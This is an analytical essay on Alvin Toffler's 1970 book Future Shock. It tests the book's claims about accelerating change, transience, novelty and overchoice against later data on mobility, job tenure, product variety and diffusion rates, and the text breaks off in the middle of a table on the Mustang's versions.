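# Alvin Toffler's Future Shock (1970): its thesis, argument and evidence

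## The book, its thesis and the case that change is speeding up

*Future Shock* is a 1970 book by the American journalist Alvin Toffler about what happens to people when their society changes faster than they can adjust. Toffler held that change in the rich industrial countries was accelerating, that people have a limited capacity to adapt, and that those who exceed it fall ill, become confused and stop behaving rationally. He called this condition future shock and blamed it on "too much change in too short a time". Random House published the book in July 1970, and it had reached a fifteenth printing by April 1971.

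Toffler (1928–2016) grew up in Brooklyn, the son of Polish Jewish immigrants. According to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Alvin Toffler, author of 1970 bestseller ‘Future Shock,’ dies at 87* (2016), he spent five years as a welder in the Midwest to study mass production, then covered labour for newspapers and moved on to business management. His wife, Heidi Toffler (1929–2019), worked in an aluminium foundry. Only his name appeared on the book, though in the acknowledgments he called it "in large measure, her book as well as mine". *She saw the world to come* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) credited her with much of the research and editing. She became a named co-author only later.

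The phrase "future shock" is older than the book. Toffler used it in "The Future as a Way of Life", a 1965 article in *Horizon* magazine, and said he had coined it there. But Ted Gioia's essay *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* (2023) cites a 1963 talk in which Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman had already used the phrase to describe the social paralysis caused by rapid technological change. After the article, Toffler spent five years visiting universities, laboratories and government agencies and interviewing, by his own count, hundreds of people, from Nobel prizewinners to hippies.

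Toffler revised one sentence of the article for the book. In the original passage, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016), he asked readers to imagine a whole society, including its "most traditional members", suddenly transported into a new world. In the book, he changed the phrase to "most irrational members". The edit is small, but it fits the book's turn towards medicine, since by 1970 he was writing of a real sickness, "the disease of change".

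Estimates of the book's sales range from more than 5 million copies, according to the Los Angeles Times, to the 15 million claimed on Toffler's own website. Gioia gives at least 6 million. Kirkus Reviews (1970) called the book "original for its breadth rather than its depth", which is about right. Myers (2023), in *Future Shock Explores the Impact of Change*, says the book's originality lies in its subject. Popular futurists of the 1960s were often enthusiastic about technology, and Toffler was among the first of them to ask how much change the human body and mind could take.

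### What Toffler meant by future shock

Toffler based the idea of future shock partly on culture shock, which unprepared travellers feel when the cues that normally guide their behaviour stop working, as in a place where yes may mean no and a "fixed price" is negotiable. Future shock is the same experience at home, when a new culture arrives on top of the old one. Toffler thought it was much worse than culture shock because its victims, unlike a Peace Corps volunteer, have no familiar culture to go back to.

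He took the other idea from the sociologist William Ogburn, whose "cultural lag" is the strain that arises when some parts of a society change faster than others. Toffler focused instead on the gap between how fast the environment changes and how fast people can respond to it.

Culture shock and lag don't fit together quite as neatly as Toffler suggests. A traveller in Borneo suffers from the distance between two cultures, and would suffer even if neither had changed in a century. Lag is about speed, which is central to Toffler's most distinctive claim, that the rate of change has its own effects, sometimes more important than those of its direction. The comparison with culture shock doesn't support this claim. If the claim is right, welcome changes should wear people down as well as unwelcome ones, and a society could injure its members by improving too quickly.

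The argument runs through five steps.

1. Technology, with growing knowledge as its fuel, makes society change faster and faster. Toffler calls this the accelerative thrust.
2. Faster change shortens the situations that make up a life, so people's ties to things, places, other people, organisations and ideas turn over more quickly. This turnover is transience.
3. More of those situations are unfamiliar, so past experience is less help in them, and a more varied society adds more options to choose from.
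4. Each new situation and each choice makes demands on body and mind, which can cope only within a certain band of stimulation, the adaptive range.
5. People who go beyond the band for long enough suffer future shock, and when enough of them do, so does the society.

Any of these steps can be false while the others are true. Change could accelerate, for example, while people prove more adaptive and resilient than Toffler forecast, which is roughly the view a professional futurist takes in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015). Toffler needs the first step, acceleration, mainly for his forecast that a condition already visible in 1970 would become far more common. People could be living beyond their limits even if the rate of change were high but steady.

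Toffler is open about his loose standards of evidence. He asks readers to take every "will" in the book as though "probably" or "in my opinion" came before it, and to treat dates with caution. He says writers should use hard data where they exist, but claims a right, even an obligation, to use anecdotes, impressions and the opinions of well-informed people where they don't. He compares himself to medieval mapmakers, whose maps were badly wrong but still useful to explorers. That is a fair defence of a first sketch. His remark that any outdated facts in the book help to verify its thesis about the speed of change is harder to defend, because it lets stale figures support the thesis as well as sound ones.

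### The 800th lifetime and the loop of innovation

Toffler opens his case that change is accelerating by dividing the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of roughly sixty-two years each. People spent 650 of those lifetimes in caves. Writing has existed only for the last seventy, and large numbers of people have seen printed words only in the last six. The electric motor has existed only for the last two, and most of the goods in daily use date from the 800th.

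He also cites structural changes within that single lifetime. Agriculture had dropped below 15 percent of the working population in a dozen major countries and below 6 percent in the United States. Around 1956 the United States became the first major power where white-collar workers outnumbered blue-collar ones outside farming. Toffler calls the society he expects next "super-industrial", meaning a complex, fast-paced society that depends on very advanced technology and has moved beyond materialist values.

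Toffler explains why change should keep speeding up by describing innovation as a cycle of three stages. Someone has a workable idea, someone puts it to practical use, and the result spreads through society, which gives people the material for new ideas. If each stage also takes less time than it used to, the whole cycle speeds up.

Toffler argues that change speeds up partly because new machines can be combined with old ones, as the computer was combined with sensors, radio links and power sources to make space flight possible. He notes that the number of possible combinations rises exponentially while the number of machines rises only arithmetically. The arithmetic is correct, since ten techniques allow 1,013 different combinations of two or more, and twenty allow more than a million. But nearly all of those combinations are useless, and somebody has to find the few that work. The count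 shows that people will not run out of combinations to try, but it doesn't show how quickly they will find the useful ones.

Knowledge feeds the loop, and Toffler measures its growth largely by how much is published. Europe produced perhaps 1,000 book titles a year before 1500 and 120,000 a year by 1950. Scientific journals and articles were doubling about every fifteen years. He concedes that not every book advances knowledge, so he uses the discovery of chemical elements as a rough check. Chemists found some seventy in the 450 years after Gutenberg, compared with the two or three they would have found at the earlier pace.

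Toffler relies on two studies as evidence that the stages of innovation have shortened. Frank Lynn looked at twenty major innovations, including frozen food, antibiotics and integrated circuits, and found that the average time from scientific discovery to useful product had fallen by more than 60 percent since the start of the twentieth century. Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute measured how long household appliances took to go from first sale to peak production. The average was thirty-four years for a group launched before 1920, which included the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, and eight years for a group launched between 1939 and 1959, which included television and the electric frying pan.

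### Do the figures show acceleration?

Much of Toffler's evidence shows rapid growth rather than the kind of acceleration his argument requires. Something that doubles every fifteen years adds more each year than the year before, but its doubling time stays constant. Doubling times have to shrink for the loop to be turning faster.

Toffler was startled by the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that "I was born in the middle of human history, to date, roughly." Boulding meant that for many statistical series, half of the total had accumulated within living memory. But when a quantity doubles at a steady rate, half of its running total always falls within the latest doubling period, so an observer at any earlier date on the same curve would have found the midpoint just as close. The same reasoning applies to the claim that 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. If the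 number of new scientists doubles every *T* years and each lives *L* years after entering the profession, the living share is 1 − 2^(−*L*/*T*). If *T* is fifteen and *L* is fifty, that share is 90 percent in every year.

Toffler's count of large cities also counts against his claim that change is speeding up. The world had four cities of at least a million people in 1850, nineteen in 1900 and 141 in 1960. The increase is large, but the growth rate barely changed, from 3.2 percent a year in the earlier period to 3.4 percent in the later one.

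Lynn's and Young's results are better evidence because they measure durations directly, but Young's have a serious flaw. A product launched in 1959 and studied in the mid-1960s could show a lag of six or seven years at most, not thirty-four. Products that had not yet peaked would either drop out of the sample or be counted as having peaked when they had only paused, and both errors shorten the average for the recent group. Lynn's list has the same weakness if he grouped innovations by date of discovery, because a slow one from the 1950s would not yet have become a product. The older appliances also faced unusually difficult conditions, since only about a third of American homes had electricity in 1920, and the Depression and a war followed.

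*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, a later study, shows how this kind of error arises when researchers fit mathematical models to sales data and their estimates change as more years are added. On average, each 10 percent rise in observed market penetration was accompanied by a rise of about 5 percent in the estimated market size and a fall of about 10 percent in the estimated strength of imitation, the influence of earlier buyers on later ones. With only early data, a product therefore seems to be spreading quickly through a small market.

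Christophe Van den Bulte, a marketing scholar, ran a more careful test in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000). He followed 31 electrical household goods in the United States from 1923 to 1996 and estimated how long each took to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual market. The estimated time fell from 13.8 years for a product that reached 5 percent of homes in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that reached that level in 1980. Adoption sped up by about 2 percent a year, a gentler trend than Young's averages suggest.

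Van den Bulte could then account for nearly all of the acceleration by rising purchasing power, the business cycle, demographic change and the changing mix of products, and no trend remained once he allowed for these. Toffler might reply that technology made households richer in the first place, and that new goods entered the home faster whatever the cause. Both replies seem fair, but a family that buys a television sooner because it can afford one is less obviously a victim than the families in Toffler's account, who have change forced on them.

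His figures on economic growth have aged worse. The rich countries of the OECD were growing at 4.5 to 5 percent a year in the 1960s, and Toffler concluded that their output was doubling about every fifteen years, with the doubling times still shrinking. A seventy-year life would then contain perhaps five doublings, so that society produced thirty-two times as much at its end as at its beginning. Even on his own numbers this is generous, since seventy years hold 4.7 doublings of fifteen years, which gives a factor of about 25. Small differences in the growth rate matter enormously over a lifetime:

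| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 14 | 30 times |
| 4.5 percent | 16 | 22 times |
| 3 percent | 23 | 8 times |
| 2 percent | 35 | 4 times |

Since the early 1970s rich economies have mostly grown at 2 to 3 percent a year, so they now take longer to double in size. Japan, which had the highest growth rate on Toffler's list at 9.8 percent, has grown even more slowly than that since about 1990. The Los Angeles Times counts Toffler's belief that the economy would never again turn down as one of the book's misses.

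Extrapolating from the postwar boom was respectable at the time. Toffler used *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), in which the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress put growth in American output per hour at about 3 percent a year since 1947, against 2 percent over the previous thirty-five years. The commission's chairman thought the rate might rise further. But Toffler's French example should have made him more cautious. French industrial production rose 5 percent between 1910 and 1939 and about 220 percent between 1948 and 1965, but the earlier period included a world war and a depression, and the later one included postwar reconstruction. Growth in national output also doesn't measure how unfamiliar life has become, because output includes more of the same goods, such as bread, as well as new ones.

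The urban forecast was wrong. Toffler cited an estimate that the world's urban population was growing by 6.5 percent a year, which would double it in eleven years. The world had about 1.3 billion city dwellers in 1970, so five doublings would have produced more than 40 billion by 2025, about five times the world's total population that year. The first doubling took about 25 years.

Travel speed is the only series in which doubling times clearly shrank. People first reached 100 miles per hour in the 1880s, took fifty-eight more years to reach 400, and took about twenty to double that. By the 1960s astronauts were orbiting at 18,000 miles per hour. Toffler wrote that on a graph the line for the past generation "would leap vertically off the page", but the rise was almost over by the time the book appeared. The crew of Apollo 10 had returned from the Moon at just under 25,000 miles per hour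 in May 1969, a year earlier, and no crew since has gone appreciably faster. Airline passengers still cross the Atlantic at about the speed of the first jets. The series also mixes unlike measures. It compares the average speed of a mail coach with the top speed of a chariot, and a capsule for a few astronauts with railways for millions.

### The case for a slowdown, and for a new acceleration

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied to the book in 1971 in a piece also titled *Future Shock*. He distinguished the pace of technological progress from the pace at which technology changes how people live. A nuclear power station, for example, is a great technical advance, but someone switching on a light can't tell what is generating the current. He argued that daily life changed most between 1890 and 1930, when electric light, central heating, telephones, cars, films and radio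 became common, and that it had changed slowly in the thirty years before 1971. He thought that television extended what radio had begun, and that mass air travel had much less social effect than mass rail travel had a century earlier.

Missing data aside, this exposes a weakness in Young's averages, which give the electric frying pan the same weight as the refrigerator. Robert Gordon later made McCarthy's case for the United States at book length in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), which describes a burst of improvement from 1870 to 1970 that later inventions have not matched.

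McCarthy blamed people's stress on the social, political and ideological changes of the late 1960s, and worried that anyone who mistook these for effects of technology would try to slow technology down. The chairman of the 1966 commission had also ruled out any deliberate slowing, whereas Toffler ends his book by calling for a halt to "runaway acceleration". McCarthy expected rapid change in daily life to return within five to ten years. The personal computer went on sale within that period, but took much longer to change how most people lived.

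Another objection is that the growing volume of research, which Toffler treats as a sign that change will speed up, measures effort and publication at least as much as discovery. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results across several industries and found that keeping up a given rate of improvement takes more and more researchers. If so, research still drives further change, but only because societies keep putting more effort into it.

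Gioia goes further and argues that the opposite of future shock happened. He says people are numb and absorbed by their screens, and the culture is stagnant. In his account, studios make sequels with the same actors in the same roles four decades later, the bestselling rock acts are largely those of the 1970s, and algorithms show people almost the same thing every day. His evidence is as anecdotal as Toffler's, and he is wrong to suggest that Toffler neglected social change, since the book has whole chapters on families, subcultures and ways of life. His point about culture still has some force, because a society can replace its devices every few years while its songs and stories change little. But Toffler also lists apathy and withdrawal as symptoms of future shock, so a defender can argue that the numb people Gioia describes are suffering from it. Defending the theory this way makes it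 very hard to refute.

The case for renewed acceleration now rests mostly on generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022 and spread far faster than any appliance in Young's sample. That comparison slightly favors the software, because a chatbot runs on phones and computers that people already own, while a refrigerator needed a factory, a delivery van and a wired house. The stronger argument extends Toffler's loop, in which he thought machines speed up invention by suggesting ideas to the people who use them. AI systems that carry out research tasks themselves act on the very stage that Bloom and colleagues found to be getting more expensive, and copying them is far cheaper than training researchers. McCarthy's distinction still applies, since faster research changes how people live only when its results reach their homes and jobs.

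## Shorter-lived ties and unfamiliar situations

To explain how faster change affects a person's life, Toffler divides experience into what he calls situations. Each has five components: things, a place, other people, a position in some organisation, and ideas or information. A Monday staff meeting, for example, has a table and chairs, an office, colleagues, a chain of command and an agenda. Situations also have a duration, which Toffler thought psychologists had neglected. If many situations get shorter, a person goes through more of them each month and has to shift attention more often, play more roles and make more choices.

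Toffler admits that a situation has no neat definition and that it "may be difficult to prove" that situations are getting shorter. He therefore measures transience instead, by how long people's ties to the five components last. If these ties are getting shorter, he writes, that is "powerful evidence" that situations are flowing faster. This is one of the few passages in the book that offer a way to disprove the theory.

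The average in Toffler's test can fall without any tie getting shorter. Suppose someone has ten friendships that each last thirty years, then starts to travel and adds ninety acquaintances who each last a day. The average drops from thirty years to three, though all ten friendships last as long as before. Toffler partly recognizes this, since he calls shorter average ties a "likely corollary" of having more of them. But losing old friends is very different from meeting more people briefly, and his measure doesn't distinguish between them.

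### How long people expect things to last

Toffler uses the idea of "durational expectancies", or assumptions about how long things last, to explain why some people enjoy a fast pace and others hate it. Children learn that a meal takes between fifteen minutes and an hour, that a teacher stays for a school year, and that grandparents stay much longer. Adults rely on such expectations in nearly everything they do. Someone who assumes that jobs, neighbours and products will last as long as they did in childhood keeps getting unpleasant surprises, while someone who has come to expect acceleration adjusts for it without thinking.

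Toffler counts the people who have adjusted best among the "people of the future", 2 or 3 percent of the world's population, who live in places such as Santa Monica, London and Tokyo. His best evidence that some people seek a faster pace is James Wilson's study of 517 English scientists and engineers who had emigrated to North America. Wilson found that the faster pace had attracted them, along with the pay and the laboratories. Emigrants are an unusual group, though, and the study offers little evidence of how people react to a faster pace they did not choose.

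The idea is plausible, but it implies that the harm comes from the gap between how long people expected something to last and how long it lasted, rather than from short duration itself. A short job does little damage to someone who expected a short job. Children who grow up with high turnover should then cope well as adults. Future shock should therefore fade over generations unless the length of ties keeps falling faster than people can revise their expectations, so this part of the theory depends on continued acceleration.

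Toffler and his wife sent their twelve-year-old daughter, Karen, to a supermarket a few blocks from their Manhattan apartment, and she came back without having found it. She assumed that someone had torn it down, but it was still there and she had looked on the wrong block. Toffler tells the story to show how naturally a child of her time expected buildings to vanish.

### The evidence for the five kinds of tie

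Most of the chapter on things is anecdote, including paper wedding dresses, portable playgrounds and a trade-in offer for old Barbie dolls. The strongest figures come from supermarkets, where 55 percent of the items on sale in the mid-1960s had not existed ten years earlier, and 42 percent of the products sold ten years earlier had disappeared. Toffler also gives a sensible economic explanation for disposability. Automation cuts the cost of making things, while repair is still largely done by hand, so replacing an object often costs less than mending it. Manufacturers also have less reason to build this year's model to last if next year's will be better.

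Renting shortens ties in the same way, and Toffler counted some 9,000 American stores that rented out almost everything, half of them less than five years old. He expected renting to spread to homes, since in 1969 American authorities had for the first time issued more building permits for apartments than for private houses. Mortgage Professional America's *Americans faced higher housing costs as fewer moved or married in 2024* shows that this forecast failed, giving a home ownership rate of 65 percent for the spring of 2025, about the same as in 1970. His forecast was also wrong about cars. He wrote that the average owner kept one for three and a half years, but the average car on American roads is now more than twelve years old, over twice the average age in 1970. His forecast holds up better for music, films and software, which many people now rent by the month.

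Toffler's evidence on places includes a solid official statistic, that 36.6 million Americans moved house between March 1967 and March 1968. But he adds that one in five Americans had moved every year since 1948, and a rate that holds steady for twenty years shows high turnover without acceleration. The chapter's more colourful cases, such as the Wall Street executive who flew home to Ohio every Friday, show only that such lives had become possible.

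Toffler calls most modern relationships "modular", because each side deals with one small part of the other. A customer wants a shoe salesman to find the right size and doesn't care about his marriage. Toffler defends this arrangement, which many critics of the time saw as alienation. The customer makes no demands on the salesman's religion or politics, whereas villagers who know a person well tend to police every part of his life. Toffler's main figure for how long relationships last is job tenure, since leaving a job ends many of them. A Labor Department survey found that Americans had held their current jobs for an average of 4.2 years, down from 4.6 three years earlier.

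As evidence of how turnover affects the young, Toffler cites Harry Moore of the University of Denver, who studied high school students who had moved across state or county lines up to ten times. Their test scores were much the same as their classmates', but they were more likely to avoid clubs, sports and student government. Toffler suggests that they were avoiding ties they might soon have to break. That may be right, but some may also have been left out because teams already had enough players when they arrived.

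The chapter on organisations introduces "ad-hocracy", Toffler's name for a system of temporary teams that he expected to replace bureaucracy. He explains it with an example from a foundry where he once worked as a millwright's helper. When a machine broke, the worker told the foreman, who told the production supervisor, who told the maintenance supervisor, who sent a crew. Calling maintenance directly would have skipped one or two steps. Such delays matter more as automation makes idle time more expensive and as more problems are new, since managers need more information to deal with new problems. Firms therefore bypass the hierarchy, or set up a team for one job and then dissolve it. Lockheed, for example, created an organisation of 11,000 people, planned to last five years, to build fifty-eight military transport planes.

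Toffler also reports that sixty-six of the hundred largest American industrial companies had announced major reorganisations within three years, but he gives no earlier count for comparison. He endorses a prediction by the social psychologist Warren Bennis that bureaucracy would end within "twenty-five to fifty years". That period has passed, and temporary teams are now common in software, film and consulting, but most work inside permanent companies that still have ranks, rules and departments.

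The best evidence for shorter-lived ties to ideas is Martha Wolfenstein's comparison of seven editions of *Infant Care*, a United States government handbook for parents, published between 1914 and 1951. The advice on weaning, thumb-sucking and toilet training changed so markedly that a mother who consulted it for her first child and again for her last could find different instructions. Toffler's figures on fame are weaker. He says heavyweight boxing champions held the title for an average of 5 years between 1882 and 1932, 3.2 years between 1932 and 1951, and 2.3 years between 1951 and 1967. The middle figure doesn't fit his own dates, since seven champions over nineteen years average 2.7 years each. His examples of passing celebrities include the Beatles and Bob Dylan, whose fame has lasted unusually long.

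### Moving, jobs and marriage since 1970

Moving house offers the cleanest test, because the Census Bureau has asked Americans about it in the same survey, the Current Population Survey, since 1948. The rates below for 1948 and 2016 come from the Census Bureau's *United States Mover Rate at a New Record Low* (2017), the next from Brookings' *For the first time on record, fewer than 10% of Americans moved*, and those for 2020 and 2021 from the Census Bureau's *Pandemic Did Not Disrupt Decline in Rate of People Moving* (2022). *Old/New*, by the commentator Dror Poleg, extends the series to 2023.

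| Year | Americans who had moved in the past year |
|---|---|
| 1948 | 20.2 percent |
| 2016 | 11.2 percent |
| 2019 | 9.8 percent |
| 2020 | 9.3 percent |
| 2021 | 8.4 percent |
| 2023 | about 8 percent |

The rate of moving has more than halved. Roughly 27 million people moved in the year to 2021, compared with Toffler's 36.6 million, although the population had grown by about two-thirds. The Census Bureau warns in its *CPS Historical Migration/Geographic Mobility Tables* that the pandemic may have affected the estimates for 2020 to 2022, but the rate had dropped below 10 percent before the pandemic began. In a separate Census Bureau survey, which gives higher rates, the share of people who moved also fell, from 15.4 percent in 2010 to 11.8 percent in 2024 (*Household mobility reaches record low in 2024*, 2025). Real Estate News' *Only about 1 in 10 households moved in 2024, study finds*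 (2026) reports that Harvard researchers put the share of households at 11.2 percent and saw little change in early 2025.

Poleg links the decline to an ageing population, couples with two careers, occupational licensing and, most recently, homeowners who would have to give up a cheap mortgage if they moved. The two-career couples are a particular problem for Toffler's argument, because the rise in women's employment was among the largest social changes of the period and it made it harder for many households to move.

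The evidence on jobs supports Toffler a little more. Median tenure was 4.6 years in January 2014, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median employee tenure unchanged at 4.6 years in January 2014* (2014). The decline Toffler described had started from the same figure half a century before. By January 2026 the median was 4.1 years, up from 3.9 two years earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026). Had tenure kept falling by 9 percent every three years, it would now be about eight months. The comparison is rough, since the modern median leaves out the self-employed and Toffler's average seems to cover the whole labour force.

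Job tenure has also shortened somewhat despite the steady overall median, because older workers have usually been in their jobs longer and an ageing workforce pushes the median up. Among people aged 45 to 54, EconoTimes reports a fall from 8.3 years in 1996 to 7.0 in 2026, a real but slow decline of about 16 percent over thirty years. Long ties are still common as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 30 percent of workers aged 25 and over had been with their employer for ten years or more as of January 2026.

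Toffler wrote that it "makes little difference" whether measured job turnover is rising, because the statistics miss transfers within a company, which also break up working relationships. His point about transfers is fair, but he can't reasonably use a drop from 4.6 to 4.2 years as evidence and also dismiss the same statistics in case the trend reverses.

Toffler also expected marriages to become shorter. In the chapter on the family, he predicted that it would become normal to marry several times and that the public would openly accept temporary marriages. The American divorce rate at first rose as he expected, from 3.5 per 1,000 people in 1970 to just over 5 around 1980. It has since fallen to about 2.4, partly because the marriage rate itself fell from 10.6 per 1,000 people to about 6. Divorce figures also leave out unmarried couples who live together, and these couples split up more often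 than married ones. The decline in divorce therefore doesn't show that partnerships in general last longer, but it is evidence against a future of ever more frequent remarriage.

The fall in moving is evidence against Toffler by his own test, and he called relocation perhaps the most psychologically significant kind of movement a person can make. It contradicts his general rule that faster change shortens every kind of tie. Technology can also lengthen ties, as when video calls let someone take a distant job without leaving home. The fall doesn't show that moving is harmless, however. Toffler cites Marc Fried, who studied city workers displaced by urban renewal and found reactions "strikingly similar to mourning for a lost person".

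A defender of Toffler could reply that turnover has shifted from homes and spouses to images and ideas, which now pass on a screen in seconds. This is probably the best argument left for transience, but anyone who makes it has to give up the claim that all five kinds of tie are shortening together. They also need some reason to think that watching a hundred short videos strains a person as much as leaving a neighbourhood does.

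### Novelty and the book's forecasts

Toffler also argues that what he calls the novelty ratio, the balance between unfamiliar and familiar situations in a person's life, is rising, but he never measures it. He cites a study by Michael Gurevitch at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who asked people to record everyone they had contact with over a hundred days and got about 500 names from each. Even then, a researcher could have roughly measured the novelty ratio by asking the same people to mark which encounters were unlike anything they had dealt with before, and repeating the exercise ten years later.

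High turnover also does not imply high novelty. If shoe salesmen are interchangeable, as Toffler says, a customer who meets a new one is in a familiar situation. So is an executive who moves between similar suburbs and shops at the same chain stores in each. Modular relationships and standard products let people change their surroundings often while relearning very little.

Toffler had no measurement of novelty, so his case that it was rising rests on forecasts, many of which he took from scientists. In biology, he reported a prediction by the physiologist E. S. E. Hafez that within ten to fifteen years a woman would be able to buy a frozen embryo and have her doctor implant it. The medical part was correct, as the first baby from a frozen embryo was born in Australia in 1984. The seller was also supposed to tell her the child's eye colour, adult size and probable IQ, which was far too early.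 Companies now rank embryos by predicted traits, but they can't promise much about any one child. The forecast for human cloning was clearly wrong. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg expected someone to try it within fifteen years, but scientists didn't clone a sheep from an adult cell until 1996, and nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

The same chapter describes computers, robots and the joining of humans to machines. Disneyland already had computer-controlled figures that grimaced, smiled and fired pistols, and Toffler saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build humanoids "behaviorally indistinguishable from humans" except under elaborate tests. Travellers would then wonder whether the clerk at the airline counter was a woman or a machine. He thought bodies and machines were already merging, since 13,000 American heart patients wore pacemakers and researchers were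 using nerve signals from an amputee's stump to drive an artificial limb. He also described a Cleveland team, led by the neurosurgeon Robert White, that had kept a monkey's brain alive for hours outside its body. The forecast about robots has come half true, in an order he didn't expect, since software can now pass for a person in writing and often on the telephone but no robot can yet do so across a counter.

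Toffler's chapter on experiences has proved more accurate. He predicted an industry that would sell "pre-programmed" experiences, including simulated worlds where customers could enjoy danger or visit ancient Rome without risk. Video games, theme parks and virtual reality now sell such experiences, although he pictured elaborate physical settings and most customers play at home on a screen. He also thought the industry might replace services as the foundation of the economy, which it hasn't.

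Toffler forecast that busy couples would have paid "professional parents" raise their children and would visit the children. He was wrong, since American parents, fathers especially, now spend more time on child care than parents did in the 1960s. But he also wrote that same-sex couples might marry and adopt children, and pointed to a Dutch priest who had already "married" two men. The Netherlands legalised same-sex marriage in 2001, and the United States did so nationwide in 2015.

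That last correct prediction complicates the idea of a rising novelty ratio. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1996 and about 70 percent did by the early 2020s. Within one generation, most people went from finding this family arrangement alien to finding it ordinary. Because novelty wears off, the ratio can rise only if unfamiliar situations arrive faster than people get used to them. Toffler doesn't estimate either rate.

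## More options, overchoice and the strain of deciding

Besides transience and novelty, Toffler expected people to face growing diversity, meaning more products, groups and ways of life to choose from. Many critics of the 1960s feared the opposite, that technology would give everyone the same goods, schooling and opinions. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote that "the human being is no longer in any sense the agent of choice". Toffler reduced this fear to a syllogism: technology has standardised life so far, technology will advance, and so life will become more standardised and people less free.

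Toffler thought these critics had mistaken an early stage of technology for a permanent one. A traditional assembly line turns out identical goods because switching products requires stopping the line and changing the tools. A numerically controlled machine follows a coded program, so a factory can switch products by changing the program, which makes short production runs affordable. Customers were also getting richer and could pay for goods that suited their tastes.

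Toffler's best evidence was the growing variety of groceries. Between 1950 and 1963, the number of soaps and detergents on sale in American groceries rose from 65 to 200, frozen foods from 121 to 350, and baking mixes and flours from 84 to 200. Pet foods rose more slowly, from 58 to 81. The trend continued after the book was published. The average American supermarket carried roughly 9,000 products in the mid-1970s and carries more than 30,000 today. These counts include new scents as well as new inventions, but they are hard to reconcile with a forecast that goods would become ever more uniform.

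For culture, Toffler relied on a UNESCO study by Robert Escarpit, who counted the book titles published per million people. Between 1952 and 1962 the figure rose in twenty-one of the twenty-nine main book-producing countries, and by more than half in Canada, the United States and Sweden. Toffler concluded that diversity goes with advanced technology, but the eight countries where the figure fell included Belgium, Austria and Italy as well as India and Mexico. Escarpit also counted the titles published rather than those read, so his figure can rise even when most readers buy the same few bestsellers.

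Toffler conceded that petrol stations, airports and hotels looked much the same everywhere. He blamed a backward building industry and predicted that these buildings would start to differ once construction caught up with manufacturing. They still look alike, largely because chains want customers to recognise them, so technology isn't the only cause of standardisation. Ellul's complaint was also about more than the number of goods. Someone with 200 detergents to choose from may still have no say in whether to live in a society organised around machines.

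Toffler's predictions about the media were very good. He thought television was still making tastes more uniform, but expected cable, satellites and video recording to break up its audience. He also described a proposal by Joseph Naughton, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, for a computer that would store each person's interests, scan newspapers, films and tapes, and pick out whatever matched. A personalised news feed works in a similar way. Toffler's predictions about education were poor. He expected the system of degrees, majors and credits to be "a shambles" long before 2000.

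### Choosing a way of life

Toffler welcomed most of this variety, but he worried about "overchoice", the point at which the difficulty of choosing cancels the advantages of having more options. He thought overchoice would do the most harm when people were choosing an identity.

Toffler argued that rich societies were splitting into "subcults", small groups with their own heroes, clothes and values. Some form around jobs, because specialists in different fields come to talk and live differently, and others around a hobby, an age group or a marital status. One example is a young taxi driver who lived thirty miles north of New York, spent more than $1,200 a year keeping a horse, rode in rodeos near Philadelphia and boasted of 700 surgical stitches. The rodeo gave him friends, standards to measure himself against and an identity.

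Joining a subcult usually means adopting its life style, which Toffler called a "super-decision" because it settles many smaller ones. A man who decides to be a black-jacketed motorcyclist no longer has to consider hundreds of kinds of gloves, only the few that suit the style. The decision also narrows his choice of friends and opinions. But if he later loses faith in the style, he faces all those choices again at once. Toffler thought people were most anxious and easiest to recruit when they were between styles.

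This idea complicates Toffler's case, because if subcults spare people from choosing, a society with more of them also offers more ways to escape overchoice. The taxi driver, for example, doesn't choose between rodeo, skydiving and surfing every weekend. Toffler's argument works only if people change styles so often that the strain of changing outweighs the strain each style spares them in between, and he has no figures for either.

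His main evidence that subcults were becoming shorter-lived is the decline of New York's fighting gangs, from about 200 at their peak in the 1950s to one in 1966. Gangs were fighting in the Bronx again by 1971. He also cites the hippies, who broke up into smaller groups within a few years. Neither case is strong evidence of how often an ordinary adult changes identity.

### Faster, newer and more complicated decisions

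Toffler begins his account of the strain of deciding by distinguishing "programmed" from "non-programmed" decisions. A commuter who boards the 8:05 train every morning hardly decides anything, because he settled the matter long ago. If he wonders on the way to work whether to accept a new job or buy a house, he has to think carefully because he has no routine for such questions. People need some of both kinds of decision, since they get bored with too much routine and exhausted with too little. Toffler thought an extreme lack of routine ended in psychosis.

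Habits save effort, and Toffler uses this to explain why committee members return to the same seats after lunch. Change destroys habits, so a family that moves to a new neighbourhood has to work out again where to shop, which route to take and whom to ask for help.

Toffler attributes "decision stress" to three conflicting demands. Acceleration requires people to decide faster. Novelty gives them more first-time decisions, which take longer. Diversity adds options, and each option adds information to consider.

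These demands can combine. A shopper who always buys the same detergent is unaffected when the soap shelf grows from 65 kinds to 200, because buying it is a programmed decision. If the manufacturer then drops that detergent, the shopper has to choose again from a much larger range. Rapid turnover and variety are therefore worse together than either is alone. But the shopper will probably settle on a new detergent within a week or two.

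### Counting the versions of a Mustang

Toffler's main example of overchoice is the Ford Mustang, which Ford advertised as "the one you design yourself". He quotes the critic Reyner Banham, who counted its versions by multiplying three bodies, four engines, three transmissions and four sets of engine modifications, then subtracting one combination that Ford didn't offer and adding two special models.

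3 × 4 × 3 × 4 − 1 + 2 = 145

That count leaves out colours, upholstery and optional equipment. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan reported 25 million versions of another sports car, including colours and options. The second figure is about 170,000 times the first. Toffler presents such numbers as a sign that carmakers would soon offer more variety than buyers could use.

Toffler's own footnote on information leads to a much less alarming result. He defines a bit as the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and explains that each doubling of the alternatives adds one bit. Choosing one car from *n* equally likely versions therefore takes log₂ *n* bits.

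| | Versions | Bits needed to pick one |
|---|---|---|
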